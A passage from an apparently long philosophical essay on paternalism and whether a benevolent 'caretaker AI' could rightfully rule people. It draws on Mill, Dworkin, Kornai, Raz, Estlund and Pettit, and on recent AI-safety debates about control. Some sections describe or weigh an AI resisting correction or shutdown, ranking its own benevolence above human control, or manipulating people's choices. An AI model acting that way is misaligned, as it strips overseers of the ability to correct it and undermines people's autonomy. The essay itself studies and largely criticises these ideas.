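1. this interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy
2. the other person has not consented
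3. the first person does it only because he believes it will improve the other's welfare, or in some way promote the other's interests, values or good.

A caretaker that quarantines a man with plague is protecting his neighbours, so it doesn't meet the third condition. If it blocks a gambler's bank card because he asked it to, it has his consent. If it tells a smoker what cigarettes do to the lungs, he is still as free to smoke as before. Dworkin's essay *Paternalism* (1972) adds a less obvious case, a law that limits everyone to forty hours of work a week. Each worker may want shorter hours but be unable to get them unless the others accept the same limit, in which case the law gives workers something they already want.

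In practice, legislators usually have several motives for passing a law. Rhode Island's Supreme Court upheld a motorcycle helmet law because injured riders might burden the public. Dworkin finds this reasoning very dubious, but it let the court defend the law without mentioning the rider's own good.

### Ignorance and informed choice

Soft paternalism protects people from choices they make in ignorance or without really meaning to, while hard paternalism sometimes overrides informed choices too. In *On Liberty* (1859), his classic attack on paternalism, the English philosopher John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to cross a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist would hold him back only long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him go if he knows and still wants to cross. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to stop him even then.

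Paternalists also disagree about whether they may correct people's goals. A weak paternalist would make a driver who values safety over convenience wear a seat belt, because leaving it off defeats the driver's own goal. Only a strong paternalist would make a rider wear a helmet if she really prefers the wind in her hair to safety.

Dworkin describes three smokers who show how hard it can be to tell these cases apart. The first doesn't know that smoking will probably shorten his life, so he needs information. The second knows and wants to stop but lacks the willpower, so he may welcome some compulsion. The third knows the facts but gives them too little weight because the illness is decades away. A caretaker could claim that almost anyone who disagreed with it was like the third smoker and knew the facts without appreciating them. Dworkin warns that an argument about whether somebody is rational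 may be a disguised argument about values.

The economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein hoped to avoid coercion with "nudges", which make a choice more likely without forbidding the alternatives or making them much more expensive. For example, an employer can enrol all its staff in a pension plan and let anyone leave. Another nudge is to paint the lines on a sharp bend closer together, so that drivers feel they are speeding up and slow down. The pension plan would work just as well if staff understood its purpose, but the lines depend on an illusion. A caretaker AI that talked to someone every day could learn which words and moments were most likely to persuade her. It could then largely determine what she chose while leaving every option open.

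### Kornai on firms that expect rescue

The Hungarian economist János Kornai used "paternalism" in a different sense, to describe how much a state provides for the firms and people under it. In *Economics of Shortage* (1980), his study of socialist economies, he ranked its degrees by comparing them to the stages of growing up:

- Degree 4: the state hands out goods and the recipient accepts them passively, like a baby.
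- Degree 3: the state still hands out goods, but the recipient can ask for particular ones, like a child who has learned to talk.
- Degree 2: the state gives money and the recipient decides how to spend it, like a student with an allowance.
- Degree 1: the recipient lives on its own earnings, but the state helps when it gets into trouble.
- Degree 0: the recipient lives on its own earnings and gets no help.

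Dworkin wouldn't count most of this as paternalism, because he thinks giving people goods instead of cash doesn't interfere with their liberty. But the motive is often paternalistic. The economists Currie and Gahvari conclude that paternalism is one of the leading explanations for why governments give aid in kind. A caretaker AI could keep a whole population at degree 3 or 4 without forcing anyone to do anything.

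Kornai's best-known idea concerns degree 1. A firm that keeps spending more than it earns should eventually go bankrupt, but socialist firms didn't fear this because they could count on the state to save them. Kornai (2012), in *What Economics of Shortage and The Socialist System Have to Say*, explains that he called this a soft budget constraint. Managers had little reason to watch costs or invest responsibly, and they did better by cultivating officials.

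Suppose a firm has a one-in-five chance of a fire that would destroy goods worth 100, and a sprinkler system that costs 10 would prevent the damage. The expected loss is 20, so the system is worth buying. But if the firm thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the state would cover the damage, its own expected loss falls to 8, which is less than the price of the sprinklers, so it does without them. The country then risks an average loss of 20 to save 10. Kornai (1986) argues in *The Soft Budget Constraint* that a firm's budget constraint gets softer as the firm comes to think outside help is more likely. According to Kornai (2014), in *The Soft Budget Constraint*, the damage comes from firms expecting to be rescued rather than from a single rescue.

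A benevolent caretaker would find it hard to keep people from expecting a rescue. Before a fire, its best policy is to announce that it will rescue nobody. Once a fire has put people out of work, helping them may do more good than keeping its word. Anyone who understands the caretaker's motives can predict this. Its builders could make it refuse help anyway, but then it would sometimes have to leave people in misery to discourage others from carelessness.

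Economists disagree about whether kindness was a major cause of the original problem. In 1980 Kornai blamed the state's paternal attitude toward its "children", the state-owned firms. He later explained that he had censored himself to get the book published in communist Hungary, and that the deeper cause was the Party's monopoly of power. *The Soft Budget Constraint at 40* argues that other explanations are stronger than paternalism. *János Kornai, the Austrians, and the political and economic analysis of socialism* traces soft budget constraints to competition between firms that could not make profits and tried instead to turn their control of state resources into money. If these critics are right, the history of socialist firms is weaker evidence about a kind caretaker. But as long as the firm in the fire example expects the money, it skips the sprinklers whatever the rescuer's motive.

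### People who expect rescue

Kornai thought the same could happen to people. In *Reform of the Welfare Sector in the Post-Communist Countries*, Kornai (1997) argues that those who grew up under communism learned that they didn't need to prepare for the uncertainties of tomorrow. He cites a Hungarian survey that asked people how they were preparing for old age, and 51 per cent said they hadn't thought about it yet. This is weak evidence because he gives no figure for a country without a communist past, and many Hungarians had little to save in the slump of the 1990s. His later example is closer to the theory. When Hungary rescued indebted households in 2011 and 2012, he asked whether the money was going to families in need or to people who had borrowed to buy or build homes to rent out and would now feel encouraged to try again.

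A state can fully replace the money a firm loses, but it can't give a person back a leg or a year spent in pain. A guarantee of rescue should therefore make people more careless with money than with their bodies.

Rescue also gives the rescuer a reason to interfere. Kornai wants the law to make everyone buy a minimum of health and pension insurance, because a humane society will look after uninsured people anyway, at the taxpayers' expense. He says this is not paternalism, because its motive is collective self-interest. His argument is reasonable for insurance, but if a caretaker AI paid for everybody's medical care, debts and housing, the same argument would apply to what people eat, whether they climb mountains and whom they marry. The caretaker could restrict all these choices in the name of other people, as the court in Rhode Island did with helmets. One test for a paternalistic motive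 is whether the caretaker would still impose the restriction on somebody who paid all the costs herself.

### Whether the one who knows better should decide

The argument for letting a caretaker overrule people has three premises:

1. The caretaker predicts a person's welfare better than she does.
2. Welfare is what matters.
3. Deciding for her leaves that welfare intact.

Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, gives a shorter version, that if we can prevent people from harming themselves, there is no reason not to.

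Mill objected mainly to the first premise. He argued that even the most ordinary person knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than anybody else can, and cares more about her own welfare. Society has to rely on general presumptions, which may be false or not fit her case. When it interferes in purely personal conduct, he wrote, "the odds are that it interferes wrongly". He concluded that society may use force against an adult only to protect others.

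The judge James Fitzjames Stephen replied to Mill that nobody had proved most adults know and pursue their own interests so well that compulsion can never help them. In the twentieth century the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart complained that Mill gave everyone the psychology of "a middle-aged man whose desires are relatively fixed". Mill allowed some exceptions when he discussed government services. He thought that uneducated people are poor judges of education, and that nobody judges well when making an irrevocable decision about the distant future, because they have not experienced it yet.

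A caretaker AI would weaken Mill's objection further, because it would know this woman's history instead of relying on general presumptions, and it would care about her. Researchers could test whether it predicted people's welfare better than they did themselves. They could ask it to make predictions about thousands of marriages, keep them secret for ten years, and then compare their accuracy with that of the couples' own predictions.

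But a good average would not be enough. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 marriages would be ruinous. The caretaker identifies 90 of them but also wrongly flags 90 of the 900 that would have gone well. It is right about 900 couples out of 1,000, but so is somebody who predicts that every marriage will go well. Half of the 180 marriages it would forbid are harmless. Dworkin suggests a standard of proof for paternalistic laws: "better two men ruin themselves than one man be unjustly deprived of liberty." Taken literally, this makes forbidding one good marriage as bad as allowing two ruinous ones. The caretaker should then intervene only if the chance of ruin is above two-thirds, so it would have to cut the 90 wrongly flagged marriages to fewer than 45 while still identifying the same 90 ruinous ones.

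The second premise depends on what welfare is. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026) sorts theories of the good life into four families. Welfare may consist of happiness, of getting what one wants, of things such as friendship and knowledge that are good whether or not one wants them, or of exercising virtues such as courage. A poor and often miserable poet who writes the poems she hoped to write does badly by the first theory and well by the second. A caretaker must choose a theory, or a mixture of theories, before it can predict how well her life will go.

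Mill also thought a person's way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode", even when it is not the best in itself. Dworkin considers this separate from the argument about who knows best, which creates only a presumption against paternalism that facts can overturn. The "own mode" argument rests on the idea that making one's own choices is part of being a person, so a better forecast doesn't refute it.

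A defender of the caretaker can reply that being in charge of one's own life is itself part of welfare. This makes the second premise more plausible but undermines the third, because overruling somebody then takes away some of her welfare. If welfare means only health, income and pleasant feelings, the caretaker can provide it without asking her, but few people would agree that only these things matter. The argument works only if both premises are true under the same meaning of welfare.

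The case for overruling a person's choice comes closest to succeeding when the choice itself means little to the person. A seat belt hardly affects the experience of driving, and it greatly reduces the risk of serious injury. A ban on mountaineering, as Dworkin points out, could take away an activity central to a climber's life and identity. He thinks rational people would agree in advance to some protection from their own ignorance and weakness, much as they buy insurance, especially against dangerous decisions they can't reverse. But he would require the authorities to prove the harm and to choose the least restrictive remedy, even if it was expensive and inconvenient.

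### Preferences that the caretaker shapes

Dworkin describes a parent's restrictions as a wager that the child will later see they were wise. A caretaker could defend itself the same way, by pointing to the people who are now glad it overruled them.

Suppose the caretaker steers a student away from the piano and into accountancy, with a 60 per cent chance that this is right for her. Ten years later she says she is glad. If 90 per cent of people say this when the caretaker was right, and 30 per cent when it was wrong, her approval raises the chance that it was right from 60 to 82 per cent. But the caretaker has spent those ten years influencing her work, her friends and her reading. If this influence makes people as likely to approve when the caretaker was wrong as when it was right, her approval is no evidence, and the chance stays at 60 per cent.

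This can happen without the caretaker deceiving her. People get used to the lives they have, and if she had become a pianist she might have been just as glad. The caretaker could instead go by the preferences she had before it interfered, but then it would hold a woman of forty to what she wanted at eighteen.

Dworkin's 1972 essay defined paternalism as interference with liberty of action. That would not cover a caretaker that left all of a person's options open but changed what the person wanted. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a broader definition that includes interference with a person's decision-making. The broader definition suits a caretaker AI better, because an AI that is persuasive enough has little need for force.

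Still, parents, teachers and advertisers also shape what people want, and Thaler and Sunstein argue that any way of presenting options makes some choices more likely than others, so a caretaker could not avoid influencing people. Its builders could refuse to credit it for satisfaction it produced by changing people's wishes, although they would have to estimate what people would have wanted otherwise. They could also require it to use only methods that still work on people who know about them. A plain warning would pass this test, but the painted lines on the road probably wouldn't.

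### A ruinous marriage

Elena, who is 27, wants to marry Paul. A caretaker AI with an excellent record gives a 95 per cent chance that he will gamble away her savings and that they will divorce within ten years. It could warn her, make her wait, or refuse to register the marriage.

A soft paternalist would start by making sure that Elena knows about Paul's gambling. Telling her could intrude on Paul's privacy, because the forecast may draw on his private messages and bank records. If Elena didn't know that he gambled, she may call off the wedding. If she knows but doubts the forecast, the caretaker can show her what happened to couples who ignored similar warnings. It might also impose a short delay. Dworkin suggests a waiting period for people who intend to kill themselves, and imagines a board that would have to talk to them but couldn't stop them. The caretaker could likewise require Elena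 to wait a month and discuss the forecast with somebody she trusts.

Suppose a caretaker forecasts that a woman who wants to marry Paul would probably have only a few years with him. She believes the forecast and still wants to marry him, because she would rather have a few years with him than none. She and the caretaker disagree only about whether the marriage is worth it, and a better forecast would not settle that. A forecast reliable enough to justify overruling people is usually reliable enough to convince them, so progress in prediction mainly strengthens the case for telling people what to expect.

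There are exceptions, because severe depression or addiction can leave people unable to act on what they believe. Love may also distort Elena's judgement, but most people who marry are in love, so a caretaker that treated love as an incapacity could take over most decisions to marry.

Dworkin's least restrictive remedy would be to make the marriage less ruinous. The caretaker could offer to keep Elena's savings where Paul cannot reach them, and it could make divorce quick and cheap. Some couples would then marry more rashly because they had less to lose, as Kornai's theory predicts, but this seems less harmful than forbidding marriages. If the couple had children, the caretaker could go further to protect them, since protecting third parties is not paternalism.

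Whether a person can turn back matters a great deal in career choices. A nurse who leaves his job to write novels may earn almost nothing, but he can probably return to nursing at 35, and he may consider the years well spent even if nobody publishes him. A caretaker has a stronger case for delaying a dancer who is about to ruin her spine, because she can't undo the damage. This is true even if the caretaker is equally sure that both careers will fail.

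### Perry's case against benevolent AI

In *Benevolent AI Is a Bad Idea* (2023), Miya Perry, a psychology researcher and executive coach, questions whether people have stable values they could hand over to an AI. She argues that preferences depend on the environment, and that no set of values we can describe stays the same in all environments. In her view, what people call their values are products of experience, culture, social strategy and "not a little trauma". She argues that people who think they fully understand their own values will be surprised by their behaviour in a sufficiently new situation.

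Perry attributes the wish for a final list of human values to a fear that people are too stupid, evil or insane to decide their own future. She expects projects based on this fear to reduce people's agency, whether or not anyone intends it. Her examples are small, such as a driver stuck at a red light because the driverless car in front is programmed too cautiously to turn right.

Perry bases her argument on ten years of watching individuals examine their beliefs and decisions, which is not systematic evidence. The argument is strong against a caretaker whose builders fix its goals at the start, as Goertzel proposed for the AI Nanny, but weaker against one that keeps revising its idea of what people want. Even so, the second kind would be learning from people it had already influenced. Unstable values are also a problem for people who decide for themselves. If Elena can't know what she will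 care about at 40, she is poorly placed to make a permanent commitment at 27. This is a reason to keep important decisions reversible, whoever makes them.

As an alternative, Perry imagines a chatbot that helps a young man called Jimmy, who comes home miserable because a girl did not laugh at his jokes. It asks about other times he felt that way and helps him see what those times have in common, until he recognises "I'm not worth people's time" as a habit of thought instead of a fact. The chatbot gives him no advice, but it would still influence him, and Perry acknowledges that the preferences its trainers built in would be significant.

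A user called the gears to ascension (2023) posted the essay on the forum LessWrong as *"Benevolent [ie, Ruler] AI is a bad idea" and a suggested alternative*. One commenter, Viliam, replied that nobody has to give an AI a complete account of human values. People could tell it to prevent murder and torture and otherwise leave them alone. This is a good answer to Perry's point about describing values, but as Viliam admits, the AI would still need more power than everyone who wanted to commit murder or torture.

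Another commenter, mako yass, suggested that a benevolent ruler would immediately use its power to give people more control over their lives. A user called "the gears to ascension" replied that if a good ruler would give up ruling at once, most attempts to build one would probably produce a ruler that was not benevolent. That user thought it would be better never to design the AI as a ruler. This position is stronger unless the builders can count on succeeding at the first attempt, because an AI that wrongly believes it is benevolent has no reason to step down.

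### Flourishing that people define for themselves

*Positive Alignment* (May 2026) has authors from Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere. Laukkonen and colleagues think that AI safety research has concentrated on what AI systems must not do and neglected how they could help people live well. They don't think giving people what they prefer is enough, since users may prefer flattery to truth and quick answers to understanding. But they warn that an AI that promotes flourishing can become paternalistic, especially if it has hidden values and pushes everyone towards them in the name of benevolence.

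Their solution is to make flourishing "user-authored", so that individuals and communities decide which goals the AI should pursue. They contrast "consented guidance", in which a person authorises an AI to help him act in line with his deeper goals, with "technocratic imposition", in which others set or enforce those goals for him. One man might ask his AI to help him drink less, while another might prefer an AI that simply follows instructions.

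Suppose the first man asks the AI for help with his drinking in January and tells it to stop in June. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to free him, because he knows the Sirens' song will lure him. Dworkin thinks the sailors may refuse to untie him, since a change of mind is what he wanted to guard against. The drinker may be giving in to temptation, or he may have decided that an occasional glass of wine is part of a good life. He could reduce the problem by agreeing in January that any cancellation will take effect after three days, so that the AI would not have to judge which of his two wishes was the real one.

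A harder problem arises when a community and its members define flourishing differently. A religious community might choose an AI that encourages early marriage and obedience to parents, while a seventeen-year-old daughter might want one that helps her apply to university. Letting both define flourishing doesn't determine which of them the AI should follow.

### The case for deferring

Laukkonen and colleagues compare a good AI to a doctor or a lawyer. Clients hire these professionals because they expect better judgement than their own, but the clients keep the final decision. A patient who takes a dose she could not have calculated is using her autonomy, because she has decided whom to trust. A caretaker AI could deserve the same trust. If it has chosen the better pension in nine out of ten disagreements with people like her, she will usually be worse off by her own standards if she insists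 on her own choice. If pensions bore her, she has little reason to choose for herself, apart from the risk of losing the skill.

People can also reasonably defer to others about what is worth wanting. A boy who has never played the cello can't know what he would get from it, and he may sensibly trust a teacher who says the dull first year is worth the trouble. Mill himself wrote that those who most need to become wiser and better usually desire it least. If a caretaker had often introduced a woman to things she came to love, she would have good reason to try its next suggestion, provided she could tell whether its suggestions had been good or it had just changed her tastes.

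One person's trust in a caretaker does not permit it to overrule her neighbour, who has not asked for its help. Her trust also depends on what she can find out about the caretaker. She has better grounds to trust an AI that shows her its record and its reasons than Asimov's Machine, which told Byerley's staff that the matter admitted of no explanation.

Mill thought the law should refuse to enforce a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up all his later freedom. A permanent promise to obey a caretaker AI would have the same fault, however kind the caretaker was. If a person can withdraw her trust at any time, she can let the AI choose her pension for thirty years and still marry someone it warned her about.

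## What would give a caretaker the right to rule

A caretaker AI's decisions about where to build a hospital or when to begin a quarantine have to cover everyone in the area, so a resident can't opt out of them the way she can ignore its advice about her pension without affecting anyone else. Even if the caretaker makes these decisions better than any government ever has, she may ask why she has to obey it. A stranger who walks into a badly run restaurant kitchen and gives excellent orders may be able to run the place, but that doesn't put him in charge of the cooks. Philosophers call the right to rule legitimacy, and they disagree about how far good results can provide it.

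### Authority as a service

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that authorities exist to serve the people under them, which makes their right to rule depend largely on good results. He thought a person should normally accept an authority if she will act better on the reasons she already has by following its instructions than by weighing those reasons herself. For example, a nurse already has reason to give each patient a safe dose, so if a caretaker AI works out doses more reliably than she does, she should use its figure.

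Raz thought that the caretaker's instruction should replace the nurse's own judgement rather than count as one more consideration. Suppose each question has two possible answers, the caretaker is right 90 per cent of the time, the nurse is right 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 100 questions they disagree on 34, and the caretaker is right on 27 of those. If the nurse always follows the caretaker, she is right 90 times. If she follows her own judgement in half the disagreements, and picks which half no better than by chance, she is right 80 times.

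This kind of authority varies from person to person. A pharmacologist who knows a drug better than the caretaker does has no reason to defer to it about that drug, though such cases would be rare with a superb caretaker. Raz also required that getting the right answer matter more than deciding for oneself. That is true of doses of medicine but probably not of choosing a husband. People will disagree about many cases in between, and the caretaker can't settle those disagreements by pointing to its accuracy.

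The philosopher Stephen Darwall objects that Raz's test shows only when obedience is sensible. A saver might do best to treat an investment expert's advice as binding, but if she ignores it she has been foolish and has not wronged the expert. A caretaker needs a stronger justification, because it has to enforce a quarantine against people who think the quarantine is a mistake. Raz's account works better for quarantine than for investment advice, because people already have a duty not to infect their neighbours and so have some obligation to follow an instruction that helps them fulfil it. The account therefore gives the caretaker a stronger case for controlling epidemics than for managing people's private happiness.

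### Experts and bosses

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the American philosopher David Estlund divided the case for rule by experts into three claims: some political decisions are better than others, some people know better which these are, and these people should therefore rule. He was willing to grant the first two but thought the third did not follow from them, asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

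Estlund holds that a justification for ruling people must be acceptable from every reasonable point of view. Expertise usually fails as a justification because reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. For instance, if a country gave graduates extra votes, an opponent could reasonably suspect that graduates share some bias that cancels the benefit of their education, even if nobody could identify it.

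A caretaker AI could do better than the graduates on questions with a checkable answer. If it predicted floods correctly for twenty years, nobody could reasonably deny that it was good at this. But its record on hospitals would look superb only to people who shared its view of how to weigh long journeys for villagers against lower costs for the city. A villager who rejects that weighting can reasonably deny that the caretaker is an expert on where hospitals should go.

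Estlund does think competence matters. Tossing a coin would treat everyone equally, yet few people would accept it as a way to make laws, and he defends democracy partly because he thinks it does better than a coin. He also thinks authority sometimes needs neither a vote nor actual consent, as when a flight attendant orders a passenger to help the injured after a plane crash. It would be wrong for the passenger to refuse her authority, so in Estlund's view his refusal doesn't release him from it. A caretaker that plainly knew how to stop an epidemic might acquire authority in the same way, but only over measures against the epidemic and only until it ended.

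### The kind master

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit argues that being treated well does not make a person free. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defined freedom as the absence of domination. One person dominates another if he can interfere in her choices as he pleases, even if he never does. A slave with a kind master may live exactly as she likes, but she depends on his staying kind, so she has to watch his moods and keep him happy. A law can restrict people's choices without dominating them if the people subject to it have real control over it.

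By this definition, a caretaker AI that let everyone do as they wished would still dominate them if it could stop them whenever it chose. Its defenders could answer that a kind master may turn unkind, whereas engineers might build a caretaker whose goodwill never changes. That would be an improvement, but people would still depend on the engineers' goodwill if the engineers could alter the caretaker's goals. If nobody could alter them, people would in effect live under a constitution they could never amend, even to correct a mistake.

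Some of Pettit's critics think his definition of domination is too broad. Any large enough group of neighbours could gang up on one person, so if the mere possibility of interference counts, nobody has ever been free. It seems better to treat domination as a matter of degree, depending on how easily the powerful party could interfere and who could stop it. Neighbours have to find each other, agree on a plan and risk arrest, but a caretaker with its own robots could act alone.

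### Consent and elections

The simplest way to authorise a caretaker would be to ask people for their consent. The English philosopher John Locke held that governments get their authority from the consent of the governed, and that anyone who lives in a country tacitly consents to its laws. David Hume replied that one might as well say a man consents to a captain's rule by staying on a ship, though he was carried aboard asleep and would have to jump into the sea to leave. People under a worldwide caretaker would have nowhere else to go.

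An election doesn't secure everyone's consent either, but it gives each person an equal say and lets the losers try again. If 60 per cent of voters install a caretaker that nobody can remove, the other 40 per cent lose the chance to change the majority's mind, which was a large part of their reason to accept the result.

People born later would have had no vote either. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson calculated from mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in under 19 years. He concluded that a constitution should expire after 19 years unless the living renewed it. By his rule, voters would have to renew Goertzel's AI Nanny ten times before its planned handover to another AI after 200 years.

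### Reasoning that people cannot follow

An elected government might also hand over its decisions one at a time to a system that decides better than its officials do. The philosopher John Danaher called this the "threat of algocracy", or government by algorithm, in a 2016 article that builds on Estlund's argument about experts. He argued that a legitimate procedure for public decisions has to let people take part in it and understand it. If officials rely on systems whose reasoning people can't follow, decisions may improve but become less legitimate. Society could resist such systems and lose the benefits, or try to keep a meaningful role for people within them. Danaher doubted that either would work without sacrificing other things people value.

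An obvious remedy is to make the caretaker explain its decisions. Suppose it puts a new hospital in the northern of two towns and explains that this will shorten the average patient's journey by four minutes. A resident of the southern town can check that claim, and she may know that the road north floods every winter. If the caretaker, like Asimov's Machine, gave no reason, she would have no claim to dispute.

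But any explanation of a decision that depends on ten thousand considerations will leave most of them out, and the caretaker chooses which ones to mention. A persuasive system could probably produce a satisfying explanation for either town. Outsiders could test the explanation by giving the system the same case with the journey times made equal. If it still chose the northern town, the four minutes can't have been the deciding reason. Outsiders would need access to the system to run this test, and the right to publish what they found. Mathematicians accept some proofs that are too long for anyone to read, because a simple program has checked each step. That works because mathematicians agree on what makes a step valid, whereas people don't agree on how many minutes of travel are worth a million pounds.

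Even a complete and truthful explanation would meet only half of Danaher's requirement, because people must also be able to take part in the decision. The resident's remark about the flooded road has no effect unless somebody has a duty to answer it and the power to change the decision. Few citizens understand their country's tax code either, but some officials do, other people can question those officials, and voters can dismiss the minister in charge.

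### Benevolence against control

Some writers on AI think that goodwill is a safer foundation than human control. In *A case for robust AI benevolence rather than human control*, posted on the forum LessWrong in June 2026, Lielens argued that care for people, built into an AI's motives as parental love is built into a mother's, would last longer than obedience. His summary in *The Control Paradox* (2025) is that obedience and rewards are external constraints that become brittle once the AI can get round its overseers, and that they assume whoever gives the orders deserves trust. LessWrong's moderators removed the post from the forum's public listings for breaking their rules on text written by language models, but the argument should be answered whoever wrote it.

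Mossakowski and Grass (2026) reach a similar position for a different reason. They think an AI as capable as a person might have moral status, so its makers should bring it up like a child and gradually reduce their control over it. This argument is about what people might owe the AI, and it supports the AI's claim to run its own life but not a claim to rule people.

The most telling reply to Lielens's post was a commenter's objection that a benevolent AI may be wrong about what is good for people. The commenter imagined a chatbot that decides praise is good for its users and flatters them constantly, then asked how Lielens would correct it. An AI that sincerely believes it is helping has a reason to resist correction. The writer Jamie Freestone makes the same point about rulers in general in *The perennial alignment problem*. People try to judge a ruler's values from his words and from what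 he does before he has power. Sometimes they judge correctly, but when they don't, they need a way to control him.

*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* defends concentrated power on psychological grounds. The essay is about a person who commands an obedient artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than any human, but it bears on a caretaker AI because it challenges the idea that power corrupts. It argues that rulers have mostly done harm because they needed other people's labour, feared their rivals or believed false reports, and it cites the meat campaign in Ryazan as one example. Someone with completely secure power, unlimited wealth and an honest ASI to consult would, it argues, have none of these problems, and most people are kind when kindness requires little sacrifice. The essay puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to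 99 per cent, and the chance of a truly horrible person taking control at 1 to 10 per cent.

Nobody has ever held power of that kind, so these percentages are guesses, as the essay more or less admits. One reader objected that the historical examples show rulers hurting people whenever they gained something by it, whereas a decent person refuses even when tempted. The essay's answer is that the temptations would disappear. But a ruler who craved adulation, which the essay itself lists as a risk, would still be tempted, because unlimited wealth can't buy everyone's sincere admiration.

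Its case against spreading power widely is better. If many people had AI that could invent new weapons, any one of them could cause a disaster. If a thousand groups each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing one in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster that year would be 63 per cent. The essay argues that preventing this would require watching everybody, and whoever did the watching would hold concentrated power anyway.

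Barak, who works on AI safety, takes the opposite view in *All Watched Over* (July 2026). He argues that no single party should be in charge, including a well-behaved AI, because a model's good character is "never a substitute for our democratic process". He thinks the United States has lasted 250 years because of its checks and balances, not because its presidents were saints or geniuses. He accepts that the dangers of AI are real, but notes that the Soviet spies of the McCarthy period and the terrorists whom American intelligence agencies pursued after 2001 were real too, and in hindsight he thinks the loss of liberty was not worth it. He therefore wants people to measure both the risks and how well the safeguards work.

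That advice is sound for dangers that give some warning, but nobody can learn from a catastrophe that kills everyone. Barak's remark that revolutions often produce authoritarian regimes is harder to answer. He expects that people who centralise power over AI will likewise fail to reach a decentralised future. The same doubt applies to any caretaker whose builders promise that it will give power back later.

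*Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company's 37-page draft code, meant to guide its models from 2027, aims to keep people in meaningful control of superintelligence. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, regards the code as a constitution of sorts for the company's future models, according to *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (Reuters, 2026). People could presumably keep meaningful control only if they were able to shut a model down even when it had calculated that this was a mistake.

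A democratic constitution, though, limits the rulers in the name of the public, whereas a company wrote this one and can revise it. "Human control" could mean control by Microsoft, by its customers, by a government or by voters. Lielens's best argument applies here, because a dictator would also want a perfectly obedient AI, and such an AI is only as good as the people who command it.

Builders could combine these protections by making an AI that refuses monstrous orders and also lets people stop it. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the AI's values are badly wrong and a 10 per cent chance that the people in control abuse their position, an AI that answers to nobody goes wrong 5 per cent of the time and a purely obedient one 10 per cent. If each side can block the other, a harmful plan goes ahead only when both are bad, which happens 0.5 per cent of the time if the two failures are unrelated.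 But a good plan now needs both sides to be sound, which happens only 85.5 per cent of the time on the same assumption. The failures probably are related, because the company that trains the AI is likely to be among those who control it.

### Caretakers with limited powers

A caretaker with a smaller job might be easier to justify. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, by the alignment researcher Eric Neyman, proposes a superintelligence that would do little except keep the peace. The name comes from the night-watchman state, popularised by the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which the government protects people from violence and theft and does almost nothing else. The night watchman would prevent invasions, genocides and engineered plagues, but leave ordinary murders to the police. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the night watchman would tell Russia that the attack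 would fail. If Russia went ahead, the night watchman would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. Neyman hopes that the United States and China would agree on the night watchman's duties beforehand and verify that its training followed the agreement.

This design gives up most of the benefits of a caretaker, since the night watchman would not cure diseases or run hospitals, but it gives up much less of the power. The system would need enough surveillance to catch a terrorist growing a virus. It would either stop anyone from building a comparable AI or inspect the training closely enough to be sure the new system was harmless. It would resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through a procedure fixed in advance, and it would keep making itself more capable.

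The night watchman's duties also go beyond preventing catastrophe. Neyman wants it to block premature claims to outer space. He argues that a 1700 treaty giving England the rest of the galaxy in return for Canada would not deserve respect today, because the signatories had no idea what they were giving up. He also wants it to stop extortion in negotiations between countries, so it would have to decide which threats are extortion and which are hard bargaining. A commenter noticed a related problem. States now negotiate knowing that war is the last resort. If the night watchman bans war, whatever it enforces when talks fail will determine who has the stronger position.

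The night watchman does fairly well by Estlund's standard, because almost everyone has reason to want protection from plagues and nuclear war. It does worse on consent. Neyman accepts that China might demand an exception for Taiwan, and the Taiwanese might have no part in the agreement. He would let a court-like body of people or AIs interpret the night watchman's duties where they are unclear, but would require a consensus of the major powers to change those duties or retire the system. If five powers each had an independent 80 per cent chance of agreeing to retire a faulty night watchman, the chance that all five would agree is only about 33 per cent.

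Another way to limit a caretaker is to appoint it for a fixed term. The Roman Republic appointed dictators to deal with emergencies, normally for no more than six months, and for centuries they stepped down. Julius Caesar, whose army had defeated his opponents, became dictator for life in 44 BC. A time limit therefore depends on people still being able to take power back from the caretaker. A short term also reduces continuity. A caretaker appointed for five years can't guarantee fishermen that thirty years of smaller catches will pay off, because its successor may abandon the plan.

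People could also have a right of appeal to human judges. Appeals take time and leave decisions unsettled, and they may make decisions less accurate if the caretaker is very good. Suppose the caretaker decides 10,000 disability claims a year and gets 200 wrong. Appeals come from 150 of the people whose claims it got wrong and 300 of those whose claims it got right. If the judges overturn 90 per cent of the wrong decisions they hear and 5 per cent of the right ones, they correct 135 errors and introduce 15. If the caretaker improves until it gets only 20 claims wrong, and 15 of those people appeal along with the same 300 others, the judges correct 13 or 14 errors and still introduce 15.

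At that point, a caretaker concerned only with accuracy would recommend abolishing the court. The case for keeping it would rest on Pettit's argument that people should not have to live under decisions they can't contest. The court could avoid some mistaken reversals by using a copy of the caretaker as its judge, but the copy would tend to repeat the caretaker's errors.

Neyman also considers dividing authority among several systems. One could decide what to do, a second could check that the decision was within its powers, and a third could carry it out. Alternatively, a Chinese night watchman could oversee the United States and its allies while an American one oversaw everyone else. These arrangements would be slower and less coordinated, so an epidemic might spread while two systems disagreed about a quarantine. Neyman leaves open who would settle such a dispute.

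The systems would also have to be independent in practice. Seymour Cash was a poor check on Anthropic's AI shopkeeper partly because both ran on the same model. Systems from rival developers would probably share fewer faults, though they learn from much the same text. People can also undo a formal separation, as the Cybersyn staff did when they alerted headquarters and the factory at the same time. Giving every community its own AI would divide authority further, but it would bring back the danger that one of them builds a weapon.

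### Albania's AI minister

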